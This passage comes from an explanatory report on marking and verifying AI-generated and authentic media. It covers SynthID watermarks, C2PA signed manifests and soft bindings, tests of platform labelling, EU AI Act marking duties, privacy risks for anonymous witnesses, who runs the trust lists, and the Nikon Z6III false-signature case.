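Of the 8,380 images with no detection, 1,380 are AI-made. That is about 16%, roughly half the original 30% share, but a newsroom that treated "not detected" as "real" would wrongly accept all 1,380 as real.

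In this example, getting more companies to mark their output matters much more than improving the detector. A perfect detector would barely help, because the 1,200 AI images without a recognised mark would still make up about 15% of the remaining images. If every AI image had a mark and the detector still missed 10%, their share would fall to about 4%.

### Whether wide adoption makes SynthID a standard

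SynthID is better described as a widely shared proprietary product than as a formal standard. It is becoming a standard in the everyday sense, since several large companies use it and one website reads their marks. But Google controls the technology, and companies need its agreement to join. A formal standard would also give outsiders a published specification to build from and a procedure for changing it.

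Google has a good reason for some of this secrecy. Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing the encoder or detector would make marks particularly easy to remove. C2PA can publish its whole format because its security depends on private signing keys, but current image watermarks are safer when attackers can't study the encoder and detector.

Standards bodies can still standardise how a secret watermark is used and tested. The draft JPEG Trust Part 3 covers how a watermark can connect a picture to its trust record, which would help different products work together. SynthID more urgently needs a common test, such as IEEE P3361, the draft damage test on the AMAS map, because Google designed the test behind its published figures.

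### Three kinds of robustness

Companies often call a mark "robust" without specifying what it can survive. The word covers three separate properties:

- *Surviving ordinary handling* means that the mark is still readable after uploads, compression, cropping or screenshots by people who aren't trying to remove it.
- *Resisting deliberate removal* means that someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can't easily get rid of the mark.
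- *Resisting forgery* means that someone can't put a convincing mark on content that shouldn't have it.

Signed metadata is weak on the first two because anyone can strip it, by accident or on purpose. It is much stronger against forgery because only the signer holds the private key. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* identifies only two security claims in C2PA's specifications, which are that checking tools can detect changes to the credentials and to the protected parts of the file. Neither claim guarantees that the credentials will stay attached.

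A watermark usually survives ordinary handling better than signed metadata, but forgery is a more serious worry because a detector recognises a pattern rather than checking a signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. If someone managed to put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph of a flood, officials could dismiss the photograph as fake.

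### What platforms keep and show

Tests of social media platforms can measure whether a platform keeps provenance data, whether it shows users a label, or both. According to the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post tested both in 2025 with a fake video that carried Content Credentials. The publication Indicator measured labels on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025 and again in March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with files that carried standard provenance signals.

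| Test | Uploads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | A fake video with Content Credentials | No platform kept the credentials; only YouTube disclosed anything |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos | 169 correctly labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
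| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Content from ten AI tools | 61% labelled |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the testers used different AI tools and platforms. But Indicator's two rounds covered the same platforms, and all except Instagram improved.

Some failures began before the upload. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to content from its own AI website. Meta used IPTC's documented source-type field instead. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

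A label can also hide the loss of the underlying provenance record. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip provenance signals after upload. A platform can read a picture's manifest, display "AI-generated" and then delete the manifest, so anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere shares it without the manifest.

Labels were also missing where they would have been most useful. Platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified among public posts on politically or socially sensitive subjects. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

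### How watermarks fare in independent tests

Independent results for watermarks are less encouraging than Google's. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed cropped images from Meta's own generator, according to Constantin. Cropping is ordinary handling, so the checker failed at the easiest of the three tasks. In August, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of the detectors it found.

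*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three text watermarks, including a SynthID configuration from an open-source toolkit. The detector found the SynthID mark in 59 texts, and 58 of them lost it after a change that preserved the meaning. The false alarm rate was 5.4%, far too high for evidence in court. The paper also cites a 2025 evaluation in which SynthID's detection rate on text fell to about 50% in one test and 23% in another. These results are weak evidence about SynthID for images, which have much more room for a mark than text does.

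Google does not promise that SynthID can withstand every attack. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. This is a sensible goal for labelling the large volume of AI content that people share without intending to deceive. The watermark offers much less protection against a determined propagandist, who can attack it or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

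Public detectors also let attackers check whether an attack has worked, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies make their detectors public. Google's ban on bulk checks may slow attackers, but it also restricts the researchers who could find weaknesses first.

### How a soft binding recovers a lost manifest

Watermarks and signed records are more useful when a company links them. C2PA calls such a link a *soft binding*. For the AI flood picture, it could work like this:

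1. The generator signs a manifest and saves a copy in an online database, also called a manifest store.
2. The encoder puts an identifier for that manifest into the watermark.
3. A platform recompresses the picture and strips the manifest from the file.
4. A checking tool reads the identifier from the watermark and retrieves the manifest from the store.
5. The tool checks the manifest's signature and shows the picture's history.

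Young and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways to give the public reliable results. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly argues that the two methods work best when the watermark leads back to a fuller record, rather than just repeating the same claim.

Recompression has changed the file, so the recovered manifest's hard binding no longer matches and only the watermark connects the picture to its record. If someone had painted a stranded bus into the picture after the upload, the watermark might survive and lead to a valid manifest that doesn't mention the bus. Here too, a thumbnail in the manifest would help reveal the change.

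Recovery also depends on reading the identifier correctly. A common type of identifier is 128 bits long, which would leave only 8 of SynthID-O's 136 bits for error correction, so a shorter one would be safer. The manifest store must stay online, possibly for decades, and the checking tool must know which store to query. Young and colleagues call for more research on how to run these stores, including whether they should be centralised or decentralised.

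A fingerprint can do the same job, but it becomes more prone to false matches as its database grows. Young and colleagues recommend it for manual investigations rather than for results shown to the public.

OpenAI describes its SynthID mark as a separate signal that an image came from its tools, not as a way to retrieve a lost manifest. Using the mark alongside a manifest therefore doesn't necessarily create a soft binding. If the manifest is lost, detecting the mark can still identify OpenAI as the source, but it doesn't recover the editing history.

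### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

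The code generally requires images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text is exempt. Signatories must also offer a detector, usually for free.

The code requires marks to survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. It also requires companies to measure how well their marks resist removal and forgery. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and companies may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Without a common test such as IEEE P3361, two companies can both report "robust" marks after testing them against different kinds of damage.

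On interoperability, signatories must already use established standards for signed metadata. No equivalent standard exists for watermarks, so they have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a common way for software to send files to the right detector;
- a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
- a shared detector that any other signatory can join;
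- another method that works comparably well.

Google, which signed the code in July 2026, could try to present the SynthID Detector as a shared detector. The detector already covers several companies, but Google would have to let any signatory join, including small ones. The code would then make SynthID more open without making its algorithm public.

In December 2026 the main duties under Article 50 are as follows:

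- Providers of generative AI systems launched since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the start.
- Providers of older systems have had to do so since 2 December, when their grace period ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.
- Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose this visibly since 2 August. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

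These duties fall on the companies that make AI systems and the people who use them, but much of the loss happens on social media platforms. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent deepfake labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not directly require them. So even if an AI company marks the flood picture exactly as the code requires, a platform can still remove the signed record within seconds of the upload.

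## Privacy, identity and who decides which signatures count

When a provenance record stays attached to a video, so does any personal information in the record. This can put the person who made the video at risk, in three ways:

- *Disclosure*: the record may contain the maker's name, location or other details.
- *Linking*: someone may be able to tell that two records came from the same person or device.
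- *Querying*: a service that checks the video may learn who is asking about it, and when.

Suppose a woman at the window of her flat films police beating a prisoner. She wants a court and the public to believe the video, but the police must not find out who filmed it. Leaving her name out of the video's provenance record isn't enough if the record has the same certificate as holiday pictures she posted under her own name.

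### Identity is optional, but software sets the default

Early versions of C2PA could name the people who made a file. Version 2.0 removed "identified humans" in January 2024, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum. CAWG started a month later, partly to handle identity separately. The core C2PA record now covers how tools made a file, and an optional CAWG *identity assertion* can add who is responsible for it.

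The identity assertion has its own signature. A publisher can sign it with an organisational certificate. An individual can use an intermediary, which checks, for example, a driving licence or a social media account and then issues a credential for that one file. The assertion suits a photographer who wants credit, but a witness who wants to stay anonymous should leave it out.

Creators may not know that their files carry identifying information. WITNESS, a human rights group, describes a fictional filmmaker whose editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel that she has never opened. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes WITNESS on what happens when she sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation: "Her name travels with the file." C2PA's guidance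 tells software makers to obtain creators' consent, but C2PA cannot force them to follow it.

Governments could also make identity compulsory. C2PA's own harms assessment, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, warns that states could issue certificates to all citizens and use them to persecute journalists. WITNESS adds that a law could force journalists to register before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to the specification.

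### What redaction and encryption leave behind

Even without her name, the witness's manifest could contain the time, the location, her phone's model and a thumbnail showing a curtain that she later cropped out. C2PA allows a later signer to *redact* an assertion, which means removing it from an earlier manifest and declaring the removal in the new one. She could redact the location and the thumbnail, but not the list of actions, which can include times. The label of a redacted assertion may still show what kind of information it held.

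Support for redaction is patchy. IPTC (2026) advises publishers not to rely on it yet because many tools don't implement it well.

The draft second edition of JPEG Trust Part 1, in ISO's *JPEG Trust* (2025), requires that people be able to control how private a media file is. Its anonymisation clause relies on the same redaction mechanism, but a signer can also encrypt an assertion and replace its label with a generic one, which hides even the type of information. Someone can replace part of a picture, such as a face, with a placeholder, and authorised users can restore the original. The draft forbids encrypting actions and content bindings because checking tools need them.

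| Protection | What it can hide | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| No CAWG identity assertion | Name and accounts | Certificate, time, place, device, thumbnail |
| Redaction | Place, device details, thumbnail | Actions and their times, certificate, older copies |
| JPEG Trust encryption of an assertion | Its contents and type | Actions, certificate, anything a key holder reveals |
| JPEG Trust protection of an image region | A face or other detail | The rest of the picture, earlier manifests |

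A hidden face may still be visible in an earlier manifest, because the new manifest must link back to the latest manifest of the unprotected picture, which may contain a thumbnail. The police could also force someone to hand over the decryption key. For a still from the witness's video, permanently blurring the prisoner's face would be safer.

### How certificates link one video to another

Every C2PA manifest needs a signature with an X.509 certificate, and anyone can see when two manifests use the same one. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to reduce this problem:

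| Method | Can the public link two videos? | Can the certificate's issuer link them? | Does C2PA support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reused certificate that the signer issues | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each signature | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | No | Only in part |

Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for each signature. If the witness had a Pixel 10, strangers couldn't use certificates to connect her video with her holiday pictures. The issuer still could, and so could a government with power over the issuer.

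BBS signatures let a signer reveal only selected facts from a credential, such as membership of a news agency. A zero-knowledge proof would show that a trusted certificate signed the video without revealing which one. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but today's checking tools would need changes to read the results.

Cryptography can't remove every clue to who made a file. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation signs most of its work publicly but leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone. Both sets of files show that they were made with the same software, and few people in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage. For the same reason, the witness is safer with a common phone than with a specialist app for activists.

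### Signing through a newsroom

A zero-knowledge proof could show that one of an agency's 500 photographers signed a picture without revealing which one. So for members of a trusted group, Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, goes too far when he argues that "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." The witness belongs to no such group, so Reinitz's solution is more practical for her. A trusted intermediary, such as a newsroom, confirms who she is and signs the video publicly.

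IPTC recommends a similar method called "clean slate stamping". The publisher removes all existing C2PA data, then signs a new manifest containing only what it is willing to vouch for. This is probably the witness's best option today. Its main drawback is that viewers can no longer check her phone's signature and must trust the newsroom instead. The newsroom may also know her name, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal.

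If her camera app saved the original manifest online, someone could still find it through a soft binding even after the metadata is stripped. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends making such links opt-in. But the companies that store manifests set their own privacy policies, so the newsroom should ask which app she used before it publishes.

### What watermarks and checking services can learn

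A watermark that only marks content as AI-generated is the same for everyone who uses a tool, so it reveals little about any one of them. Adding a user or session identifier would make the content traceable to that user or session. An identifier of 33 bits has about 8.6 billion possible values, enough to give everyone alive a different number. SynthID-O's payload is large enough to hold one, but that is not evidence that Google or its partners use it to identify people.

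A C2PA watermark that points to a stored manifest identifies a file rather than a person, but a company that can match the manifest to an account can trace the user. The witness could face this risk if she blurred the prisoner's face with an AI tool that adds such a watermark.

According to Rijo, Google's public SynthID Detector deletes an uploaded file after giving the result but keeps a "media signature" (a kind of fingerprint) for only 24 hours. But users have to sign in, and deleting the file does not by itself delete any record that a particular account checked something, so a newsroom should be wary of uploading a witness's video before publication.

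A tool can read a C2PA manifest on the user's own device, which can make checking it more private. But if the tool contacts a server to fetch a missing manifest or check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, the server could log the user's IP address and the time. C2PA acknowledges this "phone home" problem. Its lookup system lets a tool send the watermark's identifier rather than the whole video, but the server still receives a request.

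Signing can leave similar traces, because a phone may contact a time-stamping service as it signs. C2PA allows offline signing, with a time-stamp added before the certificate expires. The witness could wait to add the time-stamp until she reached a safer connection, but it would then prove only that the video existed by that later date.

### Who runs the trust lists

A tool that checks a signature follows a chain of certificates from the signer up to a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates. The signature counts as trusted only if that authority is on the tool's trust list.

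C2PA manages the main list through its conformance programme. Certificate authorities can join if they meet its certificate policy. Companies that make signing or checking tools must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products follow the specification and its security rules. Each signing certificate records a security level, so a checker can distinguish well-protected products from weaker ones.

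World Privacy Forum complained that C2PA had not published its criteria for the list or said who decided on entries. Its research ended just as the conformance programme opened. C2PA has since published the requirements, which answers much of the first complaint. Who decides is a harder question. According to IPTC, C2PA's steering committee consists of Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Several of these members make products that the programme assesses.

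IPTC runs a separate list for news publishers. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their company and news output, and IPTC decides whether to approve them. It checks that they publish journalism but does not judge the journalism's quality or truth. Publishers on the list used to sign C2PA manifests themselves. Now a conforming tool signs the manifest, and the publisher signs a CAWG identity assertion with a second certificate. CAWG requires compliant checking tools to support IPTC's list.

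If the witness gave her video to a listed newsroom, viewers could therefore check both the software and the publisher, but the lists would not show whether the newsroom had checked her story properly.

### Nikon's valid signatures on false photographs

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result with a valid certificate.

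Horshack didn't need to break the cryptography. The signature correctly showed that the camera had produced the file, but viewers would naturally assume that it had also photographed the scene.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked all the certificates it had issued. Revoking a certificate instructs checking tools to stop accepting it. This can't separate false pictures from genuine ones, so photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their credentials. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon told users the credentials no longer proved where their pictures came from.

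Revocation also works only if tools check for it. Some checking websites kept accepting the false pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) concluded that a complete fix would require changes to the tools. C2PA recommends saving a certificate's status in the manifest, but a status saved before anyone found the fault would still show the certificate as good. To catch such a case, a tool needs up-to-date information, and getting it may mean contacting a server, which creates a privacy risk.

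### Whether unsigned work will become suspect

Critics worry that trust lists will favour large companies and make everyone else's work look doubtful. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn’t happen* (2019) warned that people with older or niche devices might be left behind. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* recognises a risk of "epistemic injustice", in which access and privilege influence whose accounts people believe. WITNESS helped lead C2PA's work on potential harms, so the coalition has heard this objection from the start.

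Cost also limits who can sign. A certificate for signing identity assertions costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into a newsroom's production system. A large broadcaster can afford this more easily than a local news site. A witness may have only an old phone that can't sign at all.

C2PA replies that its system is opt-in, that its specification is open to non-members, and that credentials do not show whether content is true. A record from an unknown signer can still count as *Valid*. Small publishers can use commercial signing tools instead of putting their own through the conformance programme.

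These replies address who may take part, but not how people will treat those who don't. IPTC hopes that missing C2PA data "will be signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy", which is much like what the critics fear. Paquin compares the change to the web's move to encrypted connections, which should worry small publishers because browsers eventually began marking unencrypted sites as "not secure".

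The critics have the better argument. Platforms routinely strip manifests from authentic media, so a missing manifest is very weak evidence about whether a video is real. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* finds that some of C2PA's advocates have overstated what the technology can do. People who believe a credential proves content is true will be quicker to treat a missing one as a sign of deception. Checking tools should display "no record found" without a warning.

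WITNESS supports provenance, and the surveillance risks are not a reason to abandon it. At the July 2026 launch of the group's report on those risks, Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to the group's *Trustworthy by Design*. WITNESS wants legal and organisational safeguards alongside the technical ones.

### AMAS's commitment to privacy

AMAS says it is committed to privacy, but its July 2025 map does little to put this into practice. The map has no privacy category, and its entries have no field for what a standard reveals about its users. The categories don't show that JPEG Trust includes redaction and encryption.

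AMAS has no power to set privacy rules, but it could add a privacy column to the map, showing whether each standard allows anonymous signing, what users can redact and which checks contact a server. That would help a newsroom choose a safer system for sources like the witness.
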